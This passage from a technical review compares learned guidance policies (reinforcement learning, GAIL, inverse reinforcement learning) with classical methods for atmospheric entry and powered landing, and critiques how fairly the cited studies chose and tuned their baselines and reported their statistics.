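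The team simulated 5,000 flights for each set of conditions. A flight succeeded if it ended within 1 km of the target horizontally and within 1 km of the required altitude. Breaking a limit did not end a test flight, but the team counted how often it happened.

Gaudet and colleagues tested the LQR without variations in starting altitude and speed and without weakened actuators, because it performed so badly with them. They also removed the actuator delay from its tests. The results in the LQR columns below therefore come from easier flights than those in the policy columns.

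| Dispersions | Policy: success | Policy: mean miss | LQR: success | LQR: mean miss | LQR: flights breaking a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 19 m | 100% | 69 m | 0% |
| Starting state only | 100% | 47 m | 89.2% | 145 m | 3.5% |
| Starting state, plus up to 3% in lift, drag and air density | 100% | 47 m | 39.5% | 1,234 m | 8.9% |
| Starting state, plus up to 5% in lift, drag and air density | 99.98% | 50 m | 19.75% | 3,053 m | 42.1% |

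The policy broke no limit in any of these conditions. When the team raised the variation to 10%, the policy still succeeded in 99.9% of flights and broke a limit in about five (0.1%).

The LQR worked as designed without dispersions, but had trouble when the air and the vehicle differed from the model behind the stored trajectory. If the air is 3% thinner than expected, the planned density occurs about 210 m lower, so a vehicle that holds the stored altitude gets too little lift and drag. A vehicle free to choose its path can fly a little lower. Errors in the vehicle's own aerodynamics are harder to correct for. With 3% less lift and 3% more drag, the lift-to-drag ratio falls by about 6%, and a glide with unchanged commands would end several hundred kilometres short. To make up that distance, the vehicle must leave the stored trajectory early in the flight, but the LQR penalizes any deviation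 from it.

Other classical methods avoid this weakness. Predictor-correctors and onboard optimisers repeatedly compute new paths, and even the Apollo law doesn't force the vehicle back to the stored one. Gaudet and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a 2018 study by Wang and Grant in which the guidance also tracked an optimal trajectory but generated a new one at every step. That system handled off-nominal conditions better than Gaudet's LQR and broke no limits.

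They caution that a flight computer may not be able to regenerate the trajectory in six degrees of freedom in real time. That concern is fair for a system that combines guidance and control, but guidance alone rarely requires a six-degree-of-freedom trajectory. On Orion, a separate controller handled the capsule's rotation, and the predictor only had to find a bank angle.

### Separating the fixed path from the learning

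Gaudet and colleagues also ran a test that helps explain the gap. They flew their trained policy under ideal conditions and stored its speed, flight-path angle and heading along the trajectory. They then trained another recurrent network in the same environment, but rewarded it for reproducing the stored values instead of for aiming at the target from its current position. The original policy beat this learned tracker "by a large margin", though they give no figures.

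Both networks used the same training method and had a memory, so the comparison isolates the freedom to change the path. A learned controller also does much worse when it has to follow a fixed path, so at least part of the LQR's deficit comes from the fixed path and would have appeared with a neural network in the LQR's place. We can't tell how large that part is without the figures. The stored values also leave out position, which may explain some of the learned tracker's deficit. A vehicle that drifts sideways can match its stored heading perfectly and remain off to one side, and only the bonus for an accurate arrival rewards correcting that error.

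### How much tuning the LQR received

Gaudet and colleagues chose the LQR's weights by Bryson's rule, which sets each one from the largest deviation the designer will accept. Engineers often start from those values and adjust them in simulation, but Gaudet and colleagues report a single set. The policy, meanwhile, trained on well over 10,000 flights with the same kinds of dispersion as the test.

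A better LQR seems to have been available. The one tested did much better when the team removed the Coriolis force, an effect of the Earth's rotation, from the simulation, though it still trailed the policy. The Earth's rotation is entirely predictable, so a carefully designed tracker should lose little because of it.

The test with sensor errors was also harder for the LQR than for the policy. Gaudet and colleagues added errors of up to 1% to each input. The policy still succeeded in 99.98% of flights, while the LQR did so poorly that they left its results out. The policy's inputs include the distance to the target, and 1% of that distance shrinks to almost nothing as the vehicle arrives. The LQR's inputs include longitude, and a 1% error in longitude is 80 km at the end of a flight that starts at longitude zero and covers 8,000 km along the equator. Gaudet and colleagues corrected a similar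 problem with altitude by applying the error to the height above the ground rather than to the distance from the Earth's centre.

The LQR was better on one measure, final speed. With 3% dispersions, its mean error was 1 m/s, compared with 44 m/s for the policy. The task required a final speed of 1,500 m/s, but the definition of success did not include final speed, so a policy flight that missed the target by 227 m/s still counted as successful.

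The success rates also depend on the threshold for success. Johnson and colleagues worked to a 5 km requirement for their returning capsule. With 3% dispersions, the LQR's miss distance had a mean of 1,234 m and a standard deviation of 1,340 m. Cantelli's inequality limits how much of any distribution can lie far above its mean. Applied to these figures, it implies that the LQR's success rate would be at least 88%, instead of about 39.5%, if flights were judged on horizontal distance with a 5 km tolerance. The policy would still be far more accurate, but the gap in success rates would be much smaller.

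The 2021 result is good evidence that a policy able to change its path can handle dispersions under which a tracker of one fixed path fails. Gaudet and colleagues did not test predictor-correctors or onboard optimisation, so the result is very weak evidence about those methods.

### The ReFEx policy against the mission's own guidance

Cadamuro used a much stronger baseline, the onboard optimisation that DLR developed for the ReFEx mission. The network replaced only the in-flight revisions, and the navigation software and attitude controller stayed the same, so differences in the results come from the method of revision.

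The final tests ran in the six-degree-of-freedom simulator that DLR uses to qualify its own guidance software for ReFEx. It models the thrusters, the control surfaces and the shift in centre of mass as the vehicle uses up gas and bends with heat. The tests used the same kinds of dispersions as training.

A flight could reach the end point within tolerance, reach it outside tolerance, or become unstable on the way. Cadamuro treats instability as the worst outcome because the vehicle is lost in mid-flight.

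The study also included genetic programming, which produces formulas instead of a neural network. The computer starts with random formulas, swaps parts between pairs of them, makes random changes and keeps the formulas that guide the simulated vehicle best. After many generations, it produces one formula for correcting the angle of attack and another for correcting the bank angle. The formulas used the same 13 inputs as the network and were trained in the same simulator.

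Cadamuro first ran every candidate through 100 simulated flights, then picked the best for another 400. The first three columns of results below cover all 500 flights, and the last column leaves out the 100 used for selection.

| Guidance | Success | Missed the end point | Lost control | Success in the 400 later flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLR's onboard optimisation | 489 (97.8%) | 5 | 6 | 392 (98.0%) |
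| Reinforcement learning | 487 (97.4%) | 6 | 7 | 389 (97.3%) |
| Genetic programming, candidate with fewest losses of control | 483 (96.6%) | 11 | 6 | 387 (96.8%) |
| Genetic programming, candidate with most successes | 481 (96.2%) | 13 | 6 | 384 (96.0%) |

The network and DLR's classical guidance differ by two flights in 500. The later flights give a fairer comparison, because choosing a candidate for its score on a set of flights slightly inflates that score. DLR's guidance leads by three flights in those 400. Both differences are too small to rank the two methods.

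The two methods tied on a test hard enough to expose poor guidance. The uncorrected plan failed about 26% of the time, and both methods cut that to between 2% and 3%.

The network's clearest advantage is speed. It produces a command in about 0.01 milliseconds, while DLR's optimisation takes about 10 milliseconds. This matters little for ReFEx, which updates its commands every two seconds. The optimisation uses about half a percent of that time, and even on a processor a hundred times slower it would finish in one second. The time saved would matter more with a slower optimiser, such as Palmer and Rao's. However, the network has to be trained on the ground, and engineers would probably have to repeat some of that training after changing the vehicle.

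### Networks and formulas

The two learned methods are closer in performance than they appear in the table. Cadamuro trained the winning network on 60 combinations of conditions but used only 25 for genetic programming, because it has to simulate every formula in the population on every combination. A network trained on the same 25 succeeded in 97 of its first 100 flights and lost control in three. The formula with the most successes also succeeded in 97 and lost control in one.

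Genetic programming was less consistent. Cadamuro ran the whole process 15 times, and the best formula from each run succeeded in 84 to 97 of 100 flights, with a median of 95. The network has no equivalent figure.

The network also carried over better from the simple training simulator to the detailed one. Cadamuro measured the distance between the distributions of final errors in the two simulators, where zero means the distributions are identical. The median distance was 0.07 for the network and 0.14 for the formulas. However, engineers can read the formulas, limit their size during training and differentiate them. The formulas also give smooth commands without a penalty for jitter. Cadamuro suggests combining the approaches by using reinforcement learning to train a formula instead of a network.

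### What a tie on ReFEx can establish

This is the best evidence of the three that a learned policy can match current classical guidance. The baseline came from the team responsible for the vehicle, and DLR had its own reasons to make it good. The test used DLR's simulator and realistic dispersions. The result supports only the claim that a network can take over the in-flight corrections on ReFEx without a measurable loss of reliability. It does not show an improvement, and the network still depends on a classical plan.

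It is also unclear how far the result applies to a return from orbit. At its top speed, ReFEx has about a twentieth as much kinetic energy per kilogram as a vehicle in low Earth orbit. Its guidance does not have to enforce limits on heating, pressure or load, which is the hardest part of guiding an orbital entry.

ReFEx has not flown. Parsonson (2026), in *Launch of DLR’s Reusable Rocket Stage Demonstrator Slips to May 2027*, reported on 6 December that DLR had moved the launch from late 2026 to May 2027. Vibration and systems integration tests remain before the vehicle travels to its launch site in Australia. DLR designed the onboard optimisation for this flight, while Cadamuro's network is a research alternative. Both were scored in the same simulator, so the flight data will still help assess both by showing how well that simulator predicts the real vehicle.

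### Random flights as a measure of reach

Besides miss distance, it is worth comparing the reachable area, which is all the places the vehicle could end its flight without breaking a limit. Planners want to know this area before an entry. For a returning spacecraft, it determines which landing sites are available.

van Mierlo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Hypersonic Glide Vehicle Trajectory Optimization*, used soft actor-critic to train a policy that flies as far as possible in any requested direction. The study, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, simulated a military vehicle in three degrees of freedom. To check whether the policy had found the true edge of the reachable area, van Mierlo compared it with 100 million flights that used random commands.

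For each random flight, the angle of attack and bank angle were drawn from the ranges available to the policy, with the same limits on how fast they could change. The commands were held for a fixed interval before new ones were drawn. This interval varied between runs from 5 seconds to 20 minutes. Van Mierlo discarded every flight that exceeded a limit on load, dynamic pressure or temperature, and mapped where the others ended.

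The policy's reachable area was 68.1 million km², 5.1% larger than the random flights' 64.8 million km². Its longest flight was 0.38% longer, and its greatest sideways distance was 2.3% larger.

Each random flight that stays within the limits shows that its endpoint is reachable, at least in the simulator, but a place that none of them reaches may still be reachable. The area they cover is therefore a lower bound on the true one, and the policy's larger area raises that bound. The comparison would also have exposed a serious gap in the policy, such as flying well straight ahead but turning badly to one side.

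van Mierlo draws a stronger conclusion, that the policy discovered the boundaries of what the vehicle can reach. The argument is that if the policy had settled on a mediocre strategy, random sampling would eventually have found better flights. But "eventually" can be a very long time. Suppose that a nearly optimal flight needs both angles to fall within the right tenth of their range every time the computer draws new commands. The chance is 1 in 100 for each draw. For a flight with four draws it is 1 in 100 million, so the whole campaign would produce about one such flight. For a flight with six draws it is 1 in a trillion.

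Random search is therefore better at finding flights that need few changes of command than flights that need many. Consistent with this, the random flights came within half a percent of the policy for the longest flight, which needs nearly constant commands. The gap was wider for flights that turn far to one side, which need a changing bank angle. The true boundary may well lie further out than either method found. Solving for the optimal trajectory in a few dozen directions would be a much more demanding check than another 100 million random flights.

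The random campaign used about 4,000 processor-hours. Training took about three hours on a powerful workstation, and the finished policy maps a reachable area in seconds. Random search is about the least efficient method available, so this comparison is weak evidence that the policy is efficient. A more relevant comparison is with an optimiser, which has to solve the problem again for each direction but makes good use of every step.

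Van Mierlo trained the policy in a standard atmosphere with no wind or density variation, and the random flights used the same simulator. Unlike the other two studies, this one tested whether the policy could find good paths under known conditions. It did not test whether the policy can correct for conditions that differ from the model.

Van Mierlo varied the starting state, which had been fixed during training apart from location and heading. Changing the initial speed by 100 m/s changed the reachable area by about 9% in either direction, while modest changes in altitude and flight-path angle changed it by less than 1%. Van Mierlo did not repeat the random flights for these cases. A faster vehicle has more energy and flies farther under any competent guidance, so these figures combine the effect of energy with any loss in the policy's performance outside its training conditions.

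### Choosing a current baseline

None of these three studies compared a learned policy with FNPEG or the Apollo law. For a capsule, a convincing comparison would include both, because neither is reliably better. For a winged vehicle that flies close to its heating limit, a suitable baseline is an onboard optimiser with a safety margin. It would not be enough for a network to beat only the plain version of Palmer and Rao's optimiser, which has a fault with a known fix.

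A deliberately simple baseline is also useful alongside the strong one. For example, the uncorrected ReFEx plan showed how much the guidance had to correct.

### Equal information and equal tuning

Both controllers should get the same measurements, with the same errors. This is harder than it sounds, as the problem with longitude in the LQR test shows. Memory also counts as information, so if a recurrent policy can infer that the air is thin, a predictor-corrector should have a density correction like Orion's. Otherwise the test mostly measures the value of estimating density, which classical guidance engineers have long known how to do. Simple omissions in a baseline's model can be just as damaging, as they were for FNPEG in Anderson and Braun's comparison.

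Comparisons are probably most often unequal in tuning, since researchers tend to spend more time on their own method. One remedy is to give both methods the same number of simulated flights. The LQR of Gaudet and colleagues had about twenty weights, which a standard optimisation routine could have adjusted over the same dispersed flights that trained the policy. Tuning was similarly unequal in the attitude-control tests by Fabisch and colleagues.

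The two methods should also aim at the same goal. Gaudet and colleagues gave their policy a bonus for ending within 1 km of the target and 1 km of the right altitude, which was also the criterion for success in the test. The LQR minimised its distance from a path throughout the flight and the size of its corrections. Some of its failed flights may have tracked the path quite well but missed the threshold.

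Both controllers need to be tested on new flights after tuning. Cadamuro's 400 later flights nearly meet this condition. The network led DLR's guidance by 98 to 97 in the first 100 flights, but the ranking changed slightly in the later 400, which shows why testing on new flights is useful.

### Equal dispersions and complete results

Ideally, both controllers fly each test case with the same air, vehicle and starting state, so that researchers can count the flights in which one succeeded and the other failed. On ReFEx, DLR's guidance failed in 11 flights and the network in 13, but these totals don't show how many of the failures were in the same flights. If the network also failed in all 11 flights where DLR's guidance failed, there was no flight in which only the network succeeded. If the two had no failures in common, a vehicle able to choose correctly between them could do better than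 with either alone.

The size of the dispersions matters as much as whether they are the same for both controllers. A 3% variation in air density is small compared with the 10% error that Artemis I encountered. Testing over a narrow range tends to favor whichever controller relies more on its model, while testing over exactly the range used to train the policy tends to favor the policy. It helps to test both inside and outside the training range, as Gaudet and colleagues did.

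Researchers should also report miss distance, final altitude and speed, the closest approach to each limit, the number of violations, losses of control, and thruster or flap activity, all from the same flights. A policy that lands closer to the target may have given up altitude that the parachute needs, a concern NASA raised about FNPEG in its comparison. Because averages can hide the flights that matter most, researchers should include the worst cases and report both typical and slowest update times.

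## Inverse reinforcement learning and comparison with optimal trajectories

Researchers can also judge an entry policy against the best trajectory an optimiser finds for the same flight. Unlike a comparison with another controller, this shows how much performance the policy gives up. *A Real-Time and Optimal Hypersonic Entry Guidance Method Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 study from Sun Yat-sen University, used optimal trajectories both to train a policy and to score it. Its training method comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain a set of good flights.

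### Many rewards fit the same flights

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the inverse problem as finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrated trajectories, given a model of how the vehicle moves. Each trajectory is a sequence of states and commands, and the demonstrator is usually assumed to be acting optimally.

Many rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose that a vehicle can reach its target by a steep path, with a total heat load of 300 MJ/m² and a flight time of 1,000 seconds, or by a shallow path, with 360 MJ/m² and 1,200 seconds. The demonstrator flies the steep path, which is better on both measures, so the choice does not show how the demonstrator weighs heat against time. That weighting matters on a later flight to another target, where one path would give 320 MJ/m² in 1,150 seconds and another 340 MJ/m² in 1,050 seconds.

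| Candidate reward | Steep (demonstrated) | Shallow | Path C | Path D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus heat load | −300 | −360 | −320 | −340 |
| Minus flight time | −1,000 | −1,200 | −1,150 | −1,050 |
| Minus heat load, minus half the flight time | −800 | −960 | −895 | −865 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rewards are consistent with the demonstration. The zero reward fits because it makes every path equally good, a problem that Arora and Doshi trace to early work by Ng and Russell. But on the later flight, the heat reward favours path C and the next two favour path D. We can't tell from the demonstration which reward is right, because the steep path was both cooler and faster. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, still calls the problem ill-posed for this reason.

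A common way to narrow the choice is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control* (2019) applied to aircraft paths. The method assumes that the probability of the demonstrator flying a path is proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward. If a pilot flew the steep path nine times out of ten and the shallow path otherwise, the steep path's reward would have to be higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. This rules out the zero reward but doesn't determine whether the difference comes from heat or time. More varied demonstrations would help, especially flights in which the cooler path was slower.

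### Imitation with a discriminator

The Sun Yat-sen researchers used generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon developed in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) to avoid inferring a reward first. Ho and Ermon proved that, in the simplest case, inferring a reward and then training a policy on it is equivalent to finding a policy that visits the same states and gives the same commands as often as the demonstrator does. An algorithm can therefore train a policy to match the demonstrator directly.

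GAIL trains two networks against each other. One is the policy. The other, the discriminator, takes a state and a command and outputs a number D between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the policy rather than from the examples. Training repeats three steps:

1. Fly a batch of simulated flights with the current policy.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that D rises for pairs from those flights and falls for pairs from the examples.
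3. Adjust the policy by reinforcement learning, with −log D as the reward, so that it produces more pairs that look like the examples.

Both networks work on the same expression,

E_policy[log D(s, a)] + E_examples[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH,

where s is the state, a is the command, and each E is an average over the pairs from that source. H measures how random the policy's commands are, and λ sets how much that counts. Changes to the discriminator increase the expression, and changes to the policy reduce it.

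For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator outputs p/(p + q), where p is how often a pair occurs in the policy's flights and q is how often it occurs in the examples. If the policy banks to 70° at some point three times as often as the examples do, D is 0.75 and the reward is 0.29. If it banks to 50° there only a third as often as the examples do, D is 0.25 and the reward is 1.39. Training therefore shifts the policy from 70° towards 50°. The policy receives this reward at every step, so it can learn without first reaching the target by chance.

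The simplest alternative, behavioural cloning, fits a network to the example commands by supervised learning. A small error takes the vehicle to a state that the examples don't cover, where the network's next error may be larger. GAIL reduces this problem because the policy flies whole trajectories during training and loses reward when it drifts away from the examples. In Ho and Ermon's tests on a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the demonstrator with every size of example set, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance. But GAIL needed about as much simulated experience as ordinary reinforcement learning had needed to train the demonstrators.

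### Why the discriminator is a poor reward

If training succeeds completely, p equals q everywhere and the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every pair. The reward is then 0.69 whatever the vehicle does, so it contains no information about what makes a flight good. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore say that GAIL does not recover a reward, although the Sun Yat-sen study classes GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) adds that a fully trained discriminator therefore can't be used to train a new policy from scratch.

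The match is never perfect, so the final discriminator still gives different scores to different pairs. But those scores reflect how the last policy differed from the examples. An engineer who found a low score at 60 km altitude would not know whether the vehicle was too hot, too slow, or just flying where the examples didn't go.

Shaping that rewards changes in progress doesn't alter which policy is best, so demonstrations can't show whether an inferred reward contains it. This can cause problems when the vehicle starts to respond differently to commands. For example, an inferred reward might give credit for a 60° bank because that command leads to a favourable altitude in standard air. In thinner air the same command leads somewhere else but earns the same credit, so a policy retrained on that reward may learn the wrong path. To address this, Fu and colleagues proposed splitting the discriminator's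 internal score into a reward and a shaping term.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that a reward can stay correct under every change in the dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. If the true reward has that form and the dynamics are deterministic, the paper's method can recover it up to a constant. Minimising heat load seems to suit this condition, since in a fixed atmosphere the heating rate depends only on altitude and speed. If density varies from flight to flight, the state would have to include density too.

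### Fifty examples for a reusable launch vehicle

The Sun Yat-sen researchers simulated a winged reusable launch vehicle in three degrees of freedom. The angle of attack followed a fixed schedule, 40° at high speed and less below 4,570 m/s, so the policy commanded only the bank angle, once every 2.5 seconds. The aim was to reach a target while minimizing the total heat load (the heating rate added up over the flight) and staying within the usual three path constraints.

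The examples came from GPOPS, a widely used program that searches for optimal trajectories. The user supplies an objective, the equations of motion and the conditions at the start and end of the flight, as in GPOPS-II's *Reusable Launch Vehicle Entry Problem*. The researchers generated 50 trajectories from random starting states and interpolated them at one-second intervals.

They then trained the policy with a version of PPO that ran several simulators in parallel. The reward had five parts:

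r = r_IRL + r_shaping + r_penalty + r_bonus + η

The discriminator supplies r_IRL, and the researchers wrote the other reward terms by hand. The r_shaping term penalises flight close to a limit, r_penalty grows with the final error, and r_bonus rewards an arrival that meets every condition. Breaking a limit ends the episode, and the constant η keeps the policy from learning to end flights early.

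None of the handwritten terms measures total heat load. The researchers gave that objective to GPOPS, and it influenced the policy only because the discriminator rewarded resemblance to the examples. The discriminator therefore helped train the policy but did not uncover an unknown goal, since the researchers had specified the goal themselves.

Training took about 15 hours on a desktop computer, and the results levelled off about halfway through. In 1,000 test flights from random starting states, the policy succeeded in 99.2% and never broke a path constraint. With eight failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be between about 0.35% and 1.6%.

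A flight counted as successful if it met all the constraints and ended within 0.5° of the target, measured as an angle at the Earth's centre, or about 56 km on the ground. The researchers had used half that tolerance for another vehicle, but relaxed it here because a workable solution was harder to find. A winged vehicle can correct part of such an error in its final glide, but 56 km is still much looser than the 1 km that Gaudet and colleagues required. The sample flight that the researchers describe in detail ended about 16 km from the target.

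The test also varied only the starting state. The atmosphere and the vehicle's aerodynamics matched the training model, so the 99.2% doesn't measure how well the policy performs under the density errors that caused problems for Palmer and Rao's optimiser.

Needing so few examples is a real advantage, though perhaps a modest one. The researchers estimate that supervised learning would typically need about a hundred times as much data. They report that GPOPS took an average of 28 seconds per solution on this mission, so 5,000 trajectories would take one computer about 39 hours. A few computers in parallel could produce them in less than the 15 hours of training, provided that the optimiser converged reliably.

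### 0.167 milliseconds against 28 seconds

In the study's comparison of computing time, the policy took 0.167 milliseconds to compute one bank command, and the optimiser GPOPS took 28 seconds to compute an entire trajectory. These times differ by a factor of about 168,000, but a 25-minute flight with a command every 2.5 seconds would need 600 commands. The policy would compute them in about 0.1 seconds in total, making it roughly 280 times faster than GPOPS. Some of the remaining difference may have nothing to do with the methods, because the policy ran in Python and GPOPS ran in MATLAB.

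GPOPS also lacked a previous solution to start from, which an onboard optimiser has. Palmer and Rao's optimiser, which starts from its previous solution, was about 64 times faster on average for a winged vehicle, although with a different objective and on a different computer. *Real-time entry guidance framework via an optimization-oriented quadratic programming formulation* (2026) describes another optimisation method for use during entry. Methods like these are a fairer speed comparison than a general-purpose program running offline.

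Entry networks trained without inverse reinforcement learning are also fast. *Fast Trajectory Generation with a Deep Neural Network for Hypersonic Entry Flight* (2023) reports about 0.5 milliseconds per command, and the ReFEx network is faster. As on ReFEx, the extra speed matters little for the inverse reinforcement learning policy, because it issues a command only every 2.5 seconds.

GPOPS produces a schedule of commands for one starting state and one model of the atmosphere, so a vehicle would need a tracking controller or repeated solutions to use it. The policy instead reacts to the vehicle's actual state. This is an advantage over a stored schedule, but every classical guidance law has it too. The comparison with GPOPS can show how good the policy's paths are, but not whether the policy is a better guidance law than FNPEG or an onboard optimiser, because the comparison included neither.

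### How close to optimal

Over 50 flights, the policy's total heat load was 3% higher than that of the GPOPS solutions. This is a good result for a network that was not given heat load as an explicit objective. It supports calling the policy near-optimal in the simulated conditions, if the GPOPS solutions were themselves close to optimal.

The bank angles in the examples had high-frequency jitter, which gives some reason to doubt that the examples are optimal. The researchers attribute the jitter to the difficulty of minimising heat load with GPOPS. Programs of this kind find a trajectory that small changes can't improve, but a very different one might still be better. Jitter can also be a sign that the program stopped before it had fully converged. If a better trajectory exists or the program stopped early, the true minimum would be lower and the policy would be more than 3% above it. A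 more harmless explanation is that many bank histories give nearly the same heat load, so jitter barely affects it.

Jitter doesn't seem inevitable for such vehicles. *Numerical Optimization Study of a Constrained Hypersonic Reentry Vehicle* (2024) reports highly accurate solutions to several reusable-launch-vehicle problems with little user intervention. Giving GPOPS the policy's own trajectory as an initial guess would help test the benchmark. If GPOPS then found a path with less heat than its original solution, the benchmark was too weak.

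The policy's bank commands were smoother than the optimiser's, which the researchers count in its favour. A real vehicle would follow them more easily. But the policy gives a new command only every 2.5 seconds and can't jitter faster than that, so part of the smoothness may come from the interval.

The researchers also observed that the policy departed from its examples. The discriminator's reward rose during training and then fell, which they took as a sign that the policy had found a different strategy. The falling reward is weak evidence by itself because the discriminator also keeps training, so the same flight can receive a lower reward later as the discriminator gets better at distinguishing it from the examples. The sample flight is stronger evidence. A vehicle can reduce its heat load by shortening the flight or by lowering the heating rate, and the policy reached the target sooner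 while the GPOPS trajectory slowed down as much as possible.

A different strategy is an improvement only if it lowers the heat load, and this policy's heat load was 3% higher. The policy maximised a sum of resemblance to the examples, safety margins and accurate arrival, and the best policy for that sum need not have the lowest heat load. Where the safety and arrival terms make the policy depart from the examples, the examples' optimality is no longer evidence that the policy is optimal, and only measuring its heat load can show whether it is.

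It is also unclear how much the discriminator contributed, because the researchers report no policy trained without it. It would help to train one policy with only the handwritten terms and another with those terms plus a penalty at each step proportional to the heating rate, which would add up to a penalty on the total heat load. Van Mierlo's policy learned to fly long distances from a written objective, without examples. If a written heat penalty worked as well here, the 50 trajectories would be unnecessary for training the policy, though still useful for scoring it.

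### Landings learned from a human pilot

When the demonstrator is human, nobody has written the objective down, so there is more reason to learn from examples. Arora and Doshi describe an early success in helicopter aerobatics. Researchers inferred an expert operator's preferences over 24 flight features from recorded data, then used the resulting reward to train a real remote-controlled helicopter to fly advanced maneuvers.

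Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, used GAIL to train a policy to land a small simulated drone on a parked vehicle. A human pilot flew 100 landings in 28 minutes. The policy received 15 inputs, including the drone's position and speed and the location of the landing pad in a camera image.

The policy passed the pilot's average score after about 100 rounds of training and reached the pilot's best scores after about 400. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without demonstrations, needed about 500 rounds to reach human performance. At roughly six minutes per round, 100 rounds take about 10 hours and 500 take about 50, so half an hour of a pilot's time saved many hours of computing. However, Goecks chose the best of several training settings. The study also compared the policy with a human pilot, so the result does not show how the policy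 would compare with a classical landing law.

On a simpler simulated lunar lander, Goecks tried sets of 25 to 10,035 demonstration landings, and the smallest set gave the best result. Goecks also varied other training settings at the same time, so this doesn't show that extra demonstrations do harm.

The drone policy, like the entry policy, departed from its demonstrations. It scored above the pilot's average, which an exact copy of the pilot would only have matched. Goecks could recognise the departure as an improvement because the simulator had a separate, explicit score for the landing task. Without that score, the departure could equally have been a fault.

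### An inferred reward as a requirement

Engineers could use a reward inferred from good flights as a requirement for new controllers only if it specified what to measure and what value counts as failure. GAIL's discriminator specifies neither, because its output depends on the policy it was trained against, and a score of 0.5 can mean either that a flight is indistinguishable from the examples or that the discriminator is inaccurate.

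A reward with a few named weights is easier to read, but the weights can be misleading. Town, Morrison and Kamalapurkar (2023), in *Pilot Performance modeling via observer-based inverse reinforcement learning*, tested this on a real quadcopter. An LQR controller stood in for the human pilot, so they knew the true weights on position error, heading error and effort. They flew the quadcopter 13 times and inferred the weights from each flight. The inferred weights reproduced the controller's feedback gains almost exactly, with an average error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, but they were substantially wrong and differed each time, depending on the algorithm's initial guess.

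This happened because the quadcopter's linearised model separates into independent motions. Doubling the weights on both height error and vertical effort doesn't change the best way to control height or any other motion. The flights therefore contain no information about how much the pilot cares about height compared with sideways position, and the inferred balance between the two comes from the algorithm's starting guess.

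Another difficulty is that human pilots don't behave exactly as the algorithm assumes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how far a demonstrator can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. It points out that an inaccurate reward is acceptable if the aim is only to imitate the demonstrator, but not if the aim is to learn what the demonstrator wanted. Deriving a requirement from demonstrations means learning what the pilot wanted, so it needs an accurate reward. If a pilot always flares late out of habit, the algorithm may infer that late flares are desirable.

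Even a correctly inferred reward would not guarantee that a policy stays within a safety limit, because the policy could still break the limit when doing so increases its total reward. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) avoids this problem by enforcing hard limits outside the reward.

An inferred reward could still help engineers draft a requirement. If a reward inferred from experienced pilots' flights gave great weight to sink rate just before touchdown, engineers could use the recorded flights to choose a maximum sink rate and test every controller against it. They would have to justify that limit separately, for example from the strength of the landing gear. The reusable launch vehicle required no such inference because the heat-load objective and the three limits were already in the input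 to GPOPS, so a tester can check any controller against them directly.

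## Simulated landings against classical descent guidance

Powered descent is the last part of a landing, when a vehicle brakes with its engines. Guidance has to bring it to a chosen point on the ground at almost zero speed, upright and barely rotating, before the propellant runs out. Researchers have trained networks that do this in simulation with errors of a metre or two. In two comparisons, from 2019 and 2025, networks landed much closer to the target than a classical law did. But both classical laws relied on a simpler model of the flight than the one the networks trained on, and in the 2025 study the best network usually touched down too fast.

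### Thrust, propellant and time

For a point mass close to the ground, the velocity v and mass m change as follows:

dv/dt = T/m + g

dm/dt = −|T| / (I_sp g₀)

T is the thrust, g is the local gravity and g₀ is 9.8 m/s². The specific impulse, I_sp, measures how much push the engine gets from each kilogram of propellant. Using the least propellant means minimising ∫|T| dt.

The longer a vehicle stays in the air, the more propellant it burns, because the engine has to hold it up. A 2,000 kg Mars lander with a specific impulse of 225 seconds burns about 3.4 kg for every second it hovers. Thrust has a lower limit as well as an upper one, since most large engines can't throttle down smoothly to zero. If the engine is fixed to the body, the vehicle has to tilt to accelerate sideways, then straighten up before touchdown.

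### Three classical laws and what each minimises

The Apollo lunar module followed a path in which each coordinate was a polynomial in time. Wibben, Gaudet and colleagues, in *Multiple Sliding Surface Guidance for Planetary Landing* (2013), explain that Curiosity used the same idea for the three segments of its powered descent. A fifth-order polynomial has six coefficients, just enough to match the position, velocity and acceleration at both ends. Once the designer has chosen the flight time, the computer solves for the coefficients algebraically. This law doesn't minimise any quantity, but Solari (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Guidance for Pinpoint Landing on Mars*, notes that its propellant use is close to the minimum near the planned trajectory.

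Energy-optimal feedback, which several papers call DR/DV, minimises ½∫|a|² dt, where a is the acceleration from thrust. With no limit on thrust, the solution is

a = −6r/t² − 4v/t − g,

where r is the position relative to the target and t is the time left. For a Mars lander 2,400 m up, falling at 80 m/s with 40 seconds left, the vertical part is −9.0 + 8.0 + 3.7 = 2.7 m/s² upwards. Squaring the acceleration makes hard braking expensive, so this law spreads the braking out. The descent that uses the least propellant typically does the opposite, with full thrust, then minimum thrust, then full thrust again.

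Convex optimisation minimises propellant use directly, subject to the thrust limits and, if needed, a constraint that keeps the vehicle within a cone above the landing site, clear of terrain. The lower thrust limit makes the set of allowed thrusts non-convex, because full thrust to the left and full thrust to the right are both allowed but their average, zero thrust, is not. Lossless convexification fixes this by adding a variable Γ with |T| ≤ Γ and T_min ≤ Γ ≤ T_max, and minimising ∫Γ dt. The new problem allows thrusts below T_min, but for the standard landing problem its optimal solution provably has |T| = Γ, so it also solves the original problem.

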